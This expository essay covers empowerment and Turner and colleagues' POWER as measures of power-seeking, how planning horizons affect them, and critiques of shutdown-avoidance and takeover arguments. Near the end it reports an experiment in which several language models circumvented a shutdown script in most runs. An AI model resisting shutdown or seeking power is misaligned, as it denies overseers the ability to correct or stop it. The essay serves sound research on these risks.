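# Time-lagged empowerment as a measure of power-seeking, and what shortening its horizon does

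## Empowerment, power-seeking and three kinds of horizon

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it will later sense. It comes from information theory and is expressed in bits. An agent with three bits of empowerment can reliably bring about any one of eight different sensor readings. If an agent has zero bits, its actions have no effect on its readings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They wanted a single quantity that could guide an animal or a robot without anyone having to design a new goal for each task.

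Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have separately reached an idea that sounds similar to empowerment. They argue that agents with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and stay in operation, because both help with nearly any goal. This raises the questions of whether empowerment captures what worries these researchers, and whether an agent with a shorter horizon has less incentive to seek control. The second question is harder to state than it looks, because "horizon" can refer to at least three different quantities.

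### From actions to sensors

At each time step, an agent reads its sensor and acts. The action changes the world, and the changed world determines the next reading. Klyubin and colleagues treat the link from an action to a later reading as a communication channel, with the agent as the sender and the same agent a few steps later as the receiver. They measure the agent's control over the world, as far as the agent can perceive it, by how much information gets through this channel.

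Information theory measures this with mutual information, written I(A; S) for an action A and a sensor reading S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the reading, which is the uncertainty about it before the action is known. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If four readings are equally likely, H(S) is 2 bits. If the action determines the reading, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits. The mutual information is zero if the action makes no difference to the reading.

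Mutual information depends on the agent's habits. An agent that always presses the same button sends no message, however good the line. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the maximum over every possible way of distributing probability among the actions, and it is a property of the line alone. Empowerment is this capacity for a sequence of n actions:

E_n(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S_n | s)

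Here s is the agent's starting state, A is the sequence of n actions, p(a) is a probability distribution over such sequences, and S_n is the sensor reading at step n. We call n the lookahead.

In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that the calculation concerns only how the agent could affect the world. The p(a) that achieves the maximum therefore doesn't describe what the agent does, and an agent can sit still in a highly empowered state.

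Empowerment also depends on what the agent's sensor reports. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. The patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, so this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as one outcome if the sensor reports only the page, and as two if it also reports the hands.

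### Counting end states, with and without noise

In a deterministic world, where each action sequence leads to exactly one reading, the formula shrinks to a count. Once the sequence is known nothing about the reading is uncertain, so H(S | A) = 0 and only H(S) is left to maximise. Entropy is highest when all possible readings are equally likely. The agent can arrange this by spreading its probability evenly over the reachable readings, choosing one sequence for each. The entropy of N equally likely readings is log2 N, so

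E_n(s) = log2 (number of distinguishable end states reachable in n steps).

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an endless square grid. The agent senses its position and can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put. Its empowerment is log2 of the number of cells it can reach. With one action it can reach 5 cells, which gives 2.32 bits. Two actions allow 25 sequences but reach only 13 cells, or 3.70 bits, because some sequences end in the same place, such as left-then-up and up-then-left. In general, n actions reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so five actions reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits.

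When actions have noisy results, counting the reachable states no longer gives the agent's empowerment. If an agent has two actions, and each produces the other's result one time in ten, both end states remain reachable, but empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53 because the end state no longer identifies the action with certainty.

With noise, finding the best p(a) requires a search, and the standard tool is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm (1972). It starts with all action sequences equally likely. For each sequence, it computes how far the readings that follow it differ from the readings of the current mixture, a divergence d(a) measured in bits. It multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, and repeats. This shifts probability toward sequences with distinctive results. The average of d(a) is the running estimate of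 empowerment, and the search stops when that estimate settles.

An example with three buttons shows how the algorithm works. One button always moves the agent left, one always moves it right, and one moves it left or right at random. When each button has a probability of one third, the estimated empowerment is 0.67 bits. After one round, the probabilities are 40, 40 and 20 per cent and the estimate is 0.80 bits. Further rounds raise it to 0.89 and then 0.94, approaching 1 bit. The random button's probability falls towards zero because it gives the agent no control beyond what the other two provide.

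Empowerment takes more computation over longer lookaheads because the number of action sequences grows rapidly. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of length five and nearly ten million of length ten. Salge and colleagues warn that long lookaheads quickly become infeasible, especially with noise. So a short lookahead in a published experiment may reflect limited computing power more than a view about how far an agent should look.

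### Lag and lookahead

In both 2005 papers, a single number, n, sets how many actions the agent takes and when the sensor takes its reading. The agent acts at each step from t to t+n−1, and the sensor takes one reading at t+n, one step after the last action and n steps after the first. Neither paper sets the delay separately, although the term "time-lagged empowerment" suggests that one could.

Klyubin and colleagues knew this was a simplification. In the founding paper they remark that the information could be "smeared" over time, and they call the n-step version a special case. In the companion paper they allow other variables, such as the whole run of sensor states or the agent's memory, to replace the single reading.

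Lag is the time between an action and the sensor reading, with no further action in between. Suppose an agent controls a heating dial with three settings, and its sensor is a thermometer. A minute after the agent turns the dial, the thermometer has not moved, so the agent's empowerment is zero bits. After an hour, the three settings would produce three different temperatures, so its empowerment is log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. By the next morning, a timer has reset the heating and empowerment is zero again. The agent acts once in each case, and only the lag changes. If it instead acted sixty times at one-minute intervals, it could keep turning the dial, and the final reading would mix the effects of choices made an hour ago and a minute ago.

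N-step empowerment can be positive when time-lagged empowerment is zero. Suppose an agent can press a switch that lights a lamp for one step. Its n-step empowerment is 1 bit for every n, all of it from the last action in the sequence, but its time-lagged empowerment is zero at any lag longer than one step. Positive n-step empowerment, even at large n, therefore doesn't show that the agent can do anything lasting. This is a real limitation of the usual definition for concerns about power, where lasting influence matters a good deal. If the agent has an action that amounts to doing nothing, time-lagged empowerment at a lag of n steps can never exceed n-step empowerment, because acting once and then waiting is one of the n-step sequences.

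The standard calculation of empowerment is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop calculation, later actions can respond to what the agent senses along the way. Salge and colleagues report an example in which this feedback increases empowerment. They hypothesised that the difference would be small in most scenarios, but left this for future work to test. The hypothesis could easily fail, for example in a corridor with a door that opens at random moments.

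### Why other goals might lead to control

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The argument for acquiring resources is the simplest. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued that a wide variety of systems have subgoals about resources because most goals require physical and computational resources, and having more of them usually allows better outcomes.

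The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. An instrumental value is something an agent wants for the sake of something else, as opposed to a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that certain instrumental values raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one example. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can often make success more likely by still being around to act. So even an agent that wants only to compute the digits of pi has a reason to survive, though it places no value on survival for its own sake.

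The argument already assumes a goal that reaches into the future, so it doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the present moment. Bostrom adds that an agent may not benefit from expanding if it lacks an easy way to gather resources or faces rivals that have already taken them. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", since it suggests a psychological urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to file a tax return, for example, though doing so is a fairly convergent goal among people in modern societies.

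Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a small mathematical model of the resource argument. It divides the universe into regions, and resources make further actions possible. An agent that is indifferent to a region still has reason to strip it if doing so yields more resources than it uses and the agent can use the surplus elsewhere. The result depends heavily on the assumption that extra resources only ever add freedom of action, and they say that the theorems are not difficult. Critics such as Waser had replied to the resource argument that cooperation is a convergent goal too, so intelligent systems would become ethical. In the model, agents trade only while trading brings in more resources than taking would.

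In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow tests the instrumental convergence thesis for an agent whose desires are unknown by supposing that they are selected at random. The agent still has biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. This gives the thesis some support, but a bias is much weaker than a drive present in all advanced systems.

### Discounting

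To do mathematics with any of this one needs a model of choice over time, and the usual one is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and for each state and action the probabilities of the next state. The agent sees the present state in full, and nothing further back affects what happens next. A reward function attaches a number to each state, and a policy tells the agent which action to take where. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that a path through states s0, s1, s2 and so on is worth

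R(s0) + γR(s1) + γ²R(s2) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35 per cent of its face value. An agent with that γ would wait at most six steps for a reward twice as large as one it could have now. At γ = 0.6 it would wait only one. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) notes that as γ approaches 0, the best policy goes to the most rewarding next state. The paper uses this framework to define its own measure of control, POWER, which averages how well an agent could do from a state over many possible reward functions.

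The terms for discounting are easy to confuse. Economists and Bostrom call a discount rate high when the future counts for little, but a high discount factor γ in an MDP means that the agent is patient.

A steep enough discount discourages investment, but Bostrom points out that an agent that discounts exponentially doesn't lose interest in expanding at some later date. Suppose the agent can give up something worth c at some time to gain a benefit b after d more steps. Seen from today, both values shrink by the same factor for the wait until the investment, so that factor cancels. The investment is worthwhile whenever γ^d × b exceeds c, whether the agent makes it tomorrow or in a million years. Discounting affects the decision only through the delay between investing and benefiting, so investments with a quick return remain worthwhile even at a fairly low γ.

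Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n and ignores γ. They are right that the formula omits γ, and no choice of n fully makes up for this. Ten-step empowerment depends only on the reading at step ten, while an agent with γ = 0.9 also values rewards at steps one to nine and still gives a reward at step eleven 31 per cent of its undiscounted value.

### Three claims about control

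Three claims are easy to confuse: that a state offers much control, that an agent values control for itself, and that agents with other goals tend to seek control. The example of an agent in a small building shows how they differ. The agent starts in a lobby, where one door leads to a cupboard and another to a hall. From the hall, nine more doors lead to nine rooms. Every door locks behind the agent, and the agent can always stay where it is.

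With a lookahead of one step, the cupboard has zero bits of empowerment because the only option there is to stay. The hall has log2 10, or about 3.32 bits. This value is a property of the hall and doesn't depend on whether anyone ever enters it.

If the agent's goal is empowerment, it goes to the hall and stays there, never using the options it has gained, because every room beyond is a dead end with zero bits of empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) give an agent this kind of goal in *Keep Your Options Open*, where they use empowerment as a utility that guides the agent towards preferred states.

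An agent that wants something in the seventh room also goes to the hall, but on the next step it enters the room and its empowerment drops from 3.32 bits to zero. If the wanted thing is equally likely to be in the cupboard, the hall or any of the rooms, an agent that plans at least two steps ahead picks the hall door in ten cases out of eleven. In the remaining case it picks the cupboard, which is just as rational. This is instrumental power-seeking, a tendency that holds across most goals but not all. The empowerment maximiser and the room-seeker make the same choice in the lobby but behave quite differently one step later, so agreement on a single choice is weak evidence that empowerment predicts what goal-directed agents do.

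The founding paper does not strictly separate these ideas. Klyubin and colleagues motivate the measure with money, status among chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player), all of which are useful for getting other things. They suggest that gaining control is a good rule of thumb for anyone who doesn't know what to do. This justification is instrumental, but an agent built to follow the rule values control for its own sake. Salge and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out the state somebody wants it to reach if that state is not highly empowered. Turner and colleagues, meanwhile, prove that an action leading to more POWER need not be the best one for most goals.

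### Three things to shorten

Each of these claims has its own time horizon. The lookahead, n, is part of the measure. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues say that n captures the foresight of empowerment, and that the measure detects only features of the world that the agent's actions can reach within n steps. If the agent maximises empowerment, n is also part of its goal. If an observer only uses empowerment to measure the agent, changing n changes the measurements but not the agent.

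The planning horizon is part of how the agent values rewards, and the discount factor γ usually sets it. In one version of the lobby example, the only reward is in the seventh room, and the agent receives it once, on arrival. At γ = 0 the agent is indifferent between the two doors, since neither the cupboard nor the hall contains a reward. At any γ above zero, it takes the hall door. If the cupboard also holds a reward of 1, the agent chooses the hall only if the reward in the seventh room exceeds 1/γ, which is 1.11 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.1. Lowering γ without reaching zero can therefore steer the agent away from the hall only when there is a nearer reward.

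The training horizon is the longest delay after which a reward can still reinforce an action during learning, and it can be far longer than the agent's planning horizon. Salge and colleagues give the example of an animal that touches fire and moves away because it feels pain, without working out the risk of death. Its planning horizon may be a fraction of a second, but the evolutionary process that gave it pain ran over whole lifetimes. Klyubin and colleagues make the same point about empowerment in the companion paper of 2005. If evolution uses empowerment as the measure of fitness, the resulting agents would behave as though they were maximising it, without needing to know anything about it.

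This matters for anyone who hopes to make an agent safer by making it short-sighted. Letting each reward reinforce only the action immediately before it shortens the training horizon, but a designer would need experiments to find out how far ahead the resulting agent plans.

### Pull and level

An agent choosing between two states responds to the pull, which is the difference in empowerment between them. On the endless grid, every cell has the same empowerment, 2.32 bits at a lookahead of one and 5.93 bits at a lookahead of five. The longer lookahead more than doubles the empowerment but gives the agent no more reason to move, because the pull is still zero. Salge and colleagues call a flat map of this kind the least interesting case for applications, since it provides no gradient for choosing actions. Turner and colleagues likewise treat power-seeking as relative, comparing one action with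 another.

An agent that considers only empowerment chooses whichever option has the most, however small the margin. The size of the margin matters when the agent also weighs empowerment against something else, such as a reward or the effort of moving.

A shorter lookahead usually lowers the level, but it only sometimes weakens the pull. It does in the following case. A corridor three squares long connects the lobby to the hall, and beside it a second corridor of the same length ends in an empty closet. The agent can stay on any square but can't turn back. With a lookahead of n = 4, it can reach thirteen places from the first square of the hall's corridor and only four from the first square of the closet's, so the pull towards the hall's corridor is 1.70 bits. Cutting n to three removes the pull, because the agent can then reach four places from either square, for 2 bits each.

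In another building, shortening the horizon has the opposite effect. Suppose there are 64 rooms, and the agent can get from any room to any other given enough steps, with the option of staying put along the way. A single step from room A leads to two possible places, and a single step from room B leads to four. At a long horizon, both rooms score 6 bits because the agent can get anywhere from either, so it has no reason to prefer one. At a horizon of one step, A scores 1 bit and B scores 2 bits. Shortening the horizon lowers each room's score by at least 4 bits, but it also creates a pull toward B.

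## Three states compared under both measures

POWER, Turner and colleagues' average over many possible goals, often ranks states in the same order as empowerment. Three very small worlds show cases where the two orderings differ.

### Averaging over goals

Take a state s and a reward function R. The optimal value V*_R(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent would collect from s if it always made the best choice for R. The average of this value over many reward functions is a rough measure of how useful it is to be in s, but Turner and colleagues make two corrections. They subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no say in where it starts. They also multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, because otherwise the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is

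POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions. The second correction makes the weights on future steps add up to one, so POWER is a weighted average of the reward per step, starting with the next step.

A state's POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged. If all of them rewarded only being switched off, the switched-off state would have the highest POWER possible. Turner and colleagues' illustrations and the numbers below use a neutral distribution, in which each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One such reward averages 1/2, the larger of two averages 2/3, and the largest of k averages k/(k + 1).

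The first of the three worlds is a dead end, a single room that the agent can never leave. The second is a loop, in which the agent starts in a main room and can stay there or visit a side room, but must return from the side room at once. The third is a free pair, which also has a main room and a side room, but the agent can stay in either.

In the dead end, every step brings the same reward, so POWER is 1/2. In the free pair, the agent goes to the better room and stays there, so POWER is 2/3. Neither value depends on γ.

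In the loop, the agent stays in the main room if that room is better and shuttles between the two rooms if the side room is better. Either way, it gets the better room's reward on odd steps, which averages 2/3. On even steps it is always in the main room, where the reward averages 1/2. The even steps carry γ times as much weight as the odd ones, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| | Dead end | Loop | Free pair |
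|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, γ near 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| POWER, γ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| POWER, γ near 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| n-step empowerment, any n | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Time-lagged empowerment, lag of 2 or more | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In both the loop and the free pair, the agent could be in either room after any number of steps, so both have 1 bit of empowerment at every lookahead. The free pair still has more POWER whenever γ is above 0, because the agent can stay in the side room there but not in the loop. As with the lamp that lights for a single step, n-step empowerment doesn't measure whether an effect can last.

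Time-lagged empowerment distinguishes the free pair from the loop. Suppose the agent acts once and then stays put wherever it can. In the free pair, a move to the side room still affects where the agent is two steps later. In the loop, the agent is back in the main room by then whatever it did, so its time-lagged empowerment is zero. It is also zero in the dead end, so no single lag puts all three worlds in the same order as POWER.

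As γ falls from 1 towards 0, shortening the planning horizon, the free pair's lead in POWER over the loop shrinks from 1/12 to nothing. The loop's lead over the dead end doubles from 1/12 to 1/6, because an impatient agent cares mostly about the next step, where the loop offers a real choice. The free pair's lead over the dead end stays at 1/6. So a shorter horizon can weaken, strengthen or preserve a difference in POWER, even in worlds with only one or two rooms.

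### Where the rankings agree

Under fairly simple conditions, POWER and empowerment rank the states of a deterministic world the same way at either extreme of the planning horizon.

As γ approaches 0, only the next step counts. If the agent can reach k different states in one step (including its current state, if it can stay), it picks the best of k rewards, and POWER approaches k/(k + 1). One-step empowerment is log2 k, provided the sensor reports the state, so both measures rise with k.

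As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward matters. Suppose the agent can reach m states and stay in any of them. It travels to the best one and remains there, so POWER approaches m/(m + 1). Empowerment is log2 m once the lookahead is long enough to reach the farthest state, since an agent that arrives early can wait. In the loop, the agent can reach two states but can't stay in each of them, so POWER approaches 7/12 instead of 2/3.

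In the building with 64 connected rooms, shortening the lookahead therefore gives room B an advantage under POWER too. With γ near 1, rooms A and B both score 64/65. With γ near 0, A scores 2/3 and B scores 4/5. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore loses almost nothing by being in the worse of two such states, though an impatient one may lose a good deal.

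The two measures rank the states in the same order but space them differently. Going from one option to two adds 1 bit of empowerment, and so does going from 1,000 options to 2,000. In POWER, the first change adds 1/6 and the second about 0.0005. As a result, an agent maximizing empowerment and one maximizing POWER can choose differently under risk. For example, an agent might have to choose between a state with three options and an even gamble between a state with one option and a state with sixteen. The gamble has higher expected empowerment (2 bits against 1.58) but lower expected POWER (0.72 against 0.75, with γ near 0).

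Between the extremes, no rule converts a discount rate into a lookahead. Suppose a landing opens onto two closed rooms, and a corridor leads to an antechamber that opens onto three. The landing has more empowerment than the corridor at a lookahead of one step and less at two. Their order under POWER reverses at γ = 2/3. If the antechamber opens onto a hundred closed rooms instead, that reversal moves to γ = 0.34, but the order under empowerment still reverses between one step and two.

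### Two cases against empowerment, and a repair

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe two kinds of case in which they think empowerment gives the wrong verdict. In one, the result depends on whether the lookahead n is odd or even. An example is a hub with two side rooms, where the agent must move at every step. Starting from the hub, the agent can be in either side room after an odd number of steps, so empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it must be back at the hub, so empowerment is 0 bits. Empowerment therefore keeps alternating as n grows, and cutting n from four to three raises it. POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, since the agent spends half its time at the hub and half in the better side room.

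In the other case, two worlds differ in how much control the agent has over its route. In both, the agent passes through one of two black states and ends in one of two red ones. The choice of black state fixes the red state in the first world, while the agent can combine them freely in the second. Both worlds have 1 bit of empowerment at every lookahead, since there are two possible states at each stage. But if the rewards lie on the left-hand black state and the right-hand red state, only the agent with free combinations can be sure of collecting both. At γ = 1/2, POWER is 0.62 in the restricted world and 0.67 in the free one. The gap closes as γ approaches 0 or 1, as the agreement result implies.

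Turner and colleagues suggest repairing the measure by using the channel capacity from the agent's actions to the whole path of states that follows, while the agent keeps to a fixed rule for what to do in each state. This works quite well in the small cases. The restricted world has two possible paths and the free one has four, so they score 1 bit and 2 bits. The hub scores 1 bit with no oscillation. Among the original three worlds, the dead end allows one path, the loop two and the free pair three, so they score 0, 1 and 1.58 bits. POWER ranks these three worlds in the same order.

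The repair stays within the original framework, since Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed a run of readings to replace the single one. But it still leaves out γ, and it counts paths that no goal requires. For example, the third path in the free pair shuttles endlessly between the rooms, and no reward function makes that better than both alternatives. Turner and colleagues conclude that POWER suits MDPs better, which seems right if the aim is to predict what reward-seeking agents do. Their examples are weaker evidence against empowerment as a measure of what an agent can influence at a stated time.

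### Why most reward functions favour staying on

The main theorems don't depend on uniform random rewards. They rest on a symmetry argument, which works as follows.

An agent at a junction can turn left into a loop or right into a free pair. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the reward of each room on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes right the better choice. The agent can then do on the right whatever it could do on the left, for the same rewards, and it can also stay in the side room. The swap therefore pairs each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right, and leaves some that favour right unpaired.

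Turner and colleagues' theorems define "most" using orbits. An orbit is the set of reward functions produced by assigning one function's rewards to the states in every possible order. An action is better than an alternative for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is better under at least as many functions as it is worse. By this definition, right is better than left for most reward functions in the junction, for every γ.

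Shutdown is modeled as a terminal state, which is a dead end. If an agent can either shut down or enter a free pair, there are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the pair's two rooms. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and a very patient agent prefers the free pair in the other four. The count is the same for any three different numbers. With a thousand rooms to choose from instead of two, shutdown has the highest reward in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

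Turner and colleagues prove the general result for agents that maximise average reward, the case γ = 1. They apply it to the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die by going left or reach thousands of other outcomes by going elsewhere. Most reward functions make it better not to go left, although few of them resemble the game's own score. Because the result concerns where agents end up, it implies that a robot tends not to idle for ever in one particular spot, though it may still pass through. The robot can't pass through shutdown in the same way, because it can't leave that state once it enters.

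A shorter planning horizon weakens this tendency. With uniform rewards, the chance that an agent does better by entering the free pair than by shutting down is 1/2 + γ/6, which is 65 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 52 per cent at γ = 0.1. With a thousand interconnected rooms in place of the pair, the chance is 95 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 75 per cent at γ = 0.5. For the pair, the difference in POWER is 1/6 at every γ. POWER leaves out the reward of the state the agent is about to enter, which is nearly all that an impatient agent cares about. Given the choice between the pair and shutdown, such an agent would still avoid shutdown about half the time.

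Keeping options open can be harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase straight away, because it can't undo the breakage.

### More POWER but fewer goals

POWER measures how well agents can achieve their goals, but it does not follow from this definition that they seek it. In a counterexample in a second appendix, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward draws.

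A small building produces the same numbers. From the lobby, one door leads to a gallery and another to a landing. The agent can stay in the gallery or go on to the landing, where it must enter one of two closed rooms. With γ near 1, the gallery gives access to three places to settle, for a POWER of 3/4, and the landing to two, for 2/3. But if one of the closed rooms has the highest reward, going through the gallery wastes a step, so the agent should go straight to the landing. It should choose the gallery only when the gallery is the best place to settle, which happens one time in three.

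This happens because POWER averages over reward functions. When the gallery is the best place, the agent gains a lot by going there. In the other cases the detour delays the agent by one step, which hardly matters to a patient agent but still makes the detour the worse route. Empowerment is no better as a predictor here, since the gallery has 2 bits and the landing 1 at any lookahead of two or more. Turner and colleagues reply that the problem doesn't arise at a true fork, where each action rules out everything the other offers. There, the action leading to the larger set of long-run options has more POWER and is also better for most reward functions.

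POWER also assumes that the agent knows what to do. Some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win. Turner and colleagues construct a world where the left branch has two easily found end states and the right branch has three, two of which the agent can reach only through one particular action out of an astronomical number. With γ = 1, the right branch has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. They propose using the best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible one. The right branch then scores 1/2, and the agent is better off going left. The standard calculation of empowerment needs a similar correction, since it counts the effects of actions even if the agent doesn't know what those effects are.

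### Objections and replies

Turner and colleagues say that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite MDPs, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they haven't proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner went further in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

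In May 2023, Turner said he still considered the work's narrow technical claims correct but no longer thought them relevant in practice to AI alignment, because they rest on an unrealistic picture of what rewards do. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In actual training, a reward strengthens whatever in the system produced the rewarded action, and the trained system may not aim at reward at all. Averaging over reward functions is therefore not the same as averaging over the goals that trained agents would have. He also came to accept that studying optimal policies had been a mistake. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would require unlimited computation, so it may have little in common with what a capable but limited agent does.

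This objection is serious, but it doesn't defeat the whole argument. Turner still thought the theorems might apply to goals that an agent uses in its own planning. Which goals training produces is then an open question, and counting permutations can't answer it. Later work has tried to get closer to trained agents. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the results beyond optimal policies, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider goals that fit the agent's training. Other researchers still rely on these theorems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes power-seeking as proven or measured wherever proof and measurement are currently possible, but warns against drawing conclusions about trained policies from results about optimal ones.

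The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting itself in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, using the example of a person who would help an old lady across the street and would never rob her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes gives a person who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more permutations that favour a crime. This doesn't make it likely that the helpful person could easily have turned out a criminal. Similarly, an agent that accepts shutdown need not be lucky to have that preference if its training was reasonably good. Turner and colleagues concede that some members of an orbit are likelier than others, since designers try to specify good rewards, but they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The count is most useful when people know almost nothing about an agent's goals,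 and becomes less useful as they learn more.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but not leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make an agent safe by giving it a large, harmless place to go. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland's states, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

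I think the second answer is right, and it exposes a weakness, because the number of states in a world depends on how the modeller divides it up. An agent that wants paperclips has no preference among a thousand ways of being switched off, and may have none among many ways of being switched on. Empowerment has the same weakness. In a Dreamland of a thousand fully connected states, an agent whose sensor reports the current dream has almost 10 bits of empowerment at any lookahead.

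Even if agents avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that they would disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that an agent gains power in Turner and colleagues' sense whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which might include benefiting humanity or saving the whales. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies this reasoning to self-preservation. Survival may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, so predicting what the agent will do requires some idea of all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

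The same paper examines an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models how to comply, the resistance disappeared. The experiment is some evidence that models resist shutdown, but unclear instructions explain much of the resistance, and nothing in the task could have caused serious harm.

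*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is the most developed defence of the general idea, and replies to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney replaces MDPs with finite decision trees and allows any goals over their final outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another does and something more. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small risk to get it. Tarsney admits that these conditions are demanding, since most real choices close off some possibilities.

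When neither option includes the other, there may be no answer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving each of the rest at 1 in 12. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, because it is then certain to succeed, while the second gives it an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Both kinds of agent are possible even if no particular outcome is favoured in advance. Tarsney proves from this that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the likelier choice for every spread of goals that favours no outcome in advance.

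This limits both measures, because empowerment gives each state a single number, and POWER does too once the distribution of rewards is fixed. Each must therefore give wrong predictions for some distribution of goals. Someone who knows the actual distribution can calculate POWER from it, but the gallery shows that the state with more POWER may still be the less likely choice.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would prefer this to a position with little control, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try. In a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for that much control, the theory predicts far less.

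## A maze seen at different horizons

The worlds of the last section had only a few rooms, so looking two or three steps ahead covered almost everything. Klyubin and colleagues also tested empowerment in a larger world, a maze of ten by ten cells with walls between some of them. The agent has the same five actions and position sensor as on the endless grid, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Its n-step empowerment is again log2 of the number of cells it can reach within n moves.

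Klyubin and colleagues mapped the empowerment of every cell in the maze at lookaheads of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps. Salge and colleagues later discussed a lookahead of 100 steps.

| Lookahead | Least empowered cell | Most empowered cell | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit (2 cells in reach) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) | 1.32 bits |
| 2 | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) | 2.12 bits |
| 5 | 3.46 bits (11 cells) | 5.52 bits (46 cells) | 2.06 bits |
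| 10 | 4.50 bits (about 23 cells) | 6.41 bits (85 cells) | 1.91 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits (100 cells) | 6.64 bits (100 cells) | 0 bits |

With a horizon of one step, a cell's empowerment depends only on the walls around it. With five steps, cells near several open routes have higher empowerment than cells at the end of a winding passage. With 100 steps, every cell has the same empowerment, because the shortest route between any two cells in a 100-cell maze takes at most 99 moves.

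### Why the pull rises and then falls

A corridor of five cells in a row shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. With no moves, the agent can reach only the cell it is in. With one move, it can reach three cells from the middle and two from either end, so the middle has an advantage of 0.58 bits. With two moves, the counts are five and three, and the advantage grows to 0.74 bits. The middle count then stays at five while the end count rises by one with each move, so the advantage falls to 0.32 bits at three moves and to zero at four.

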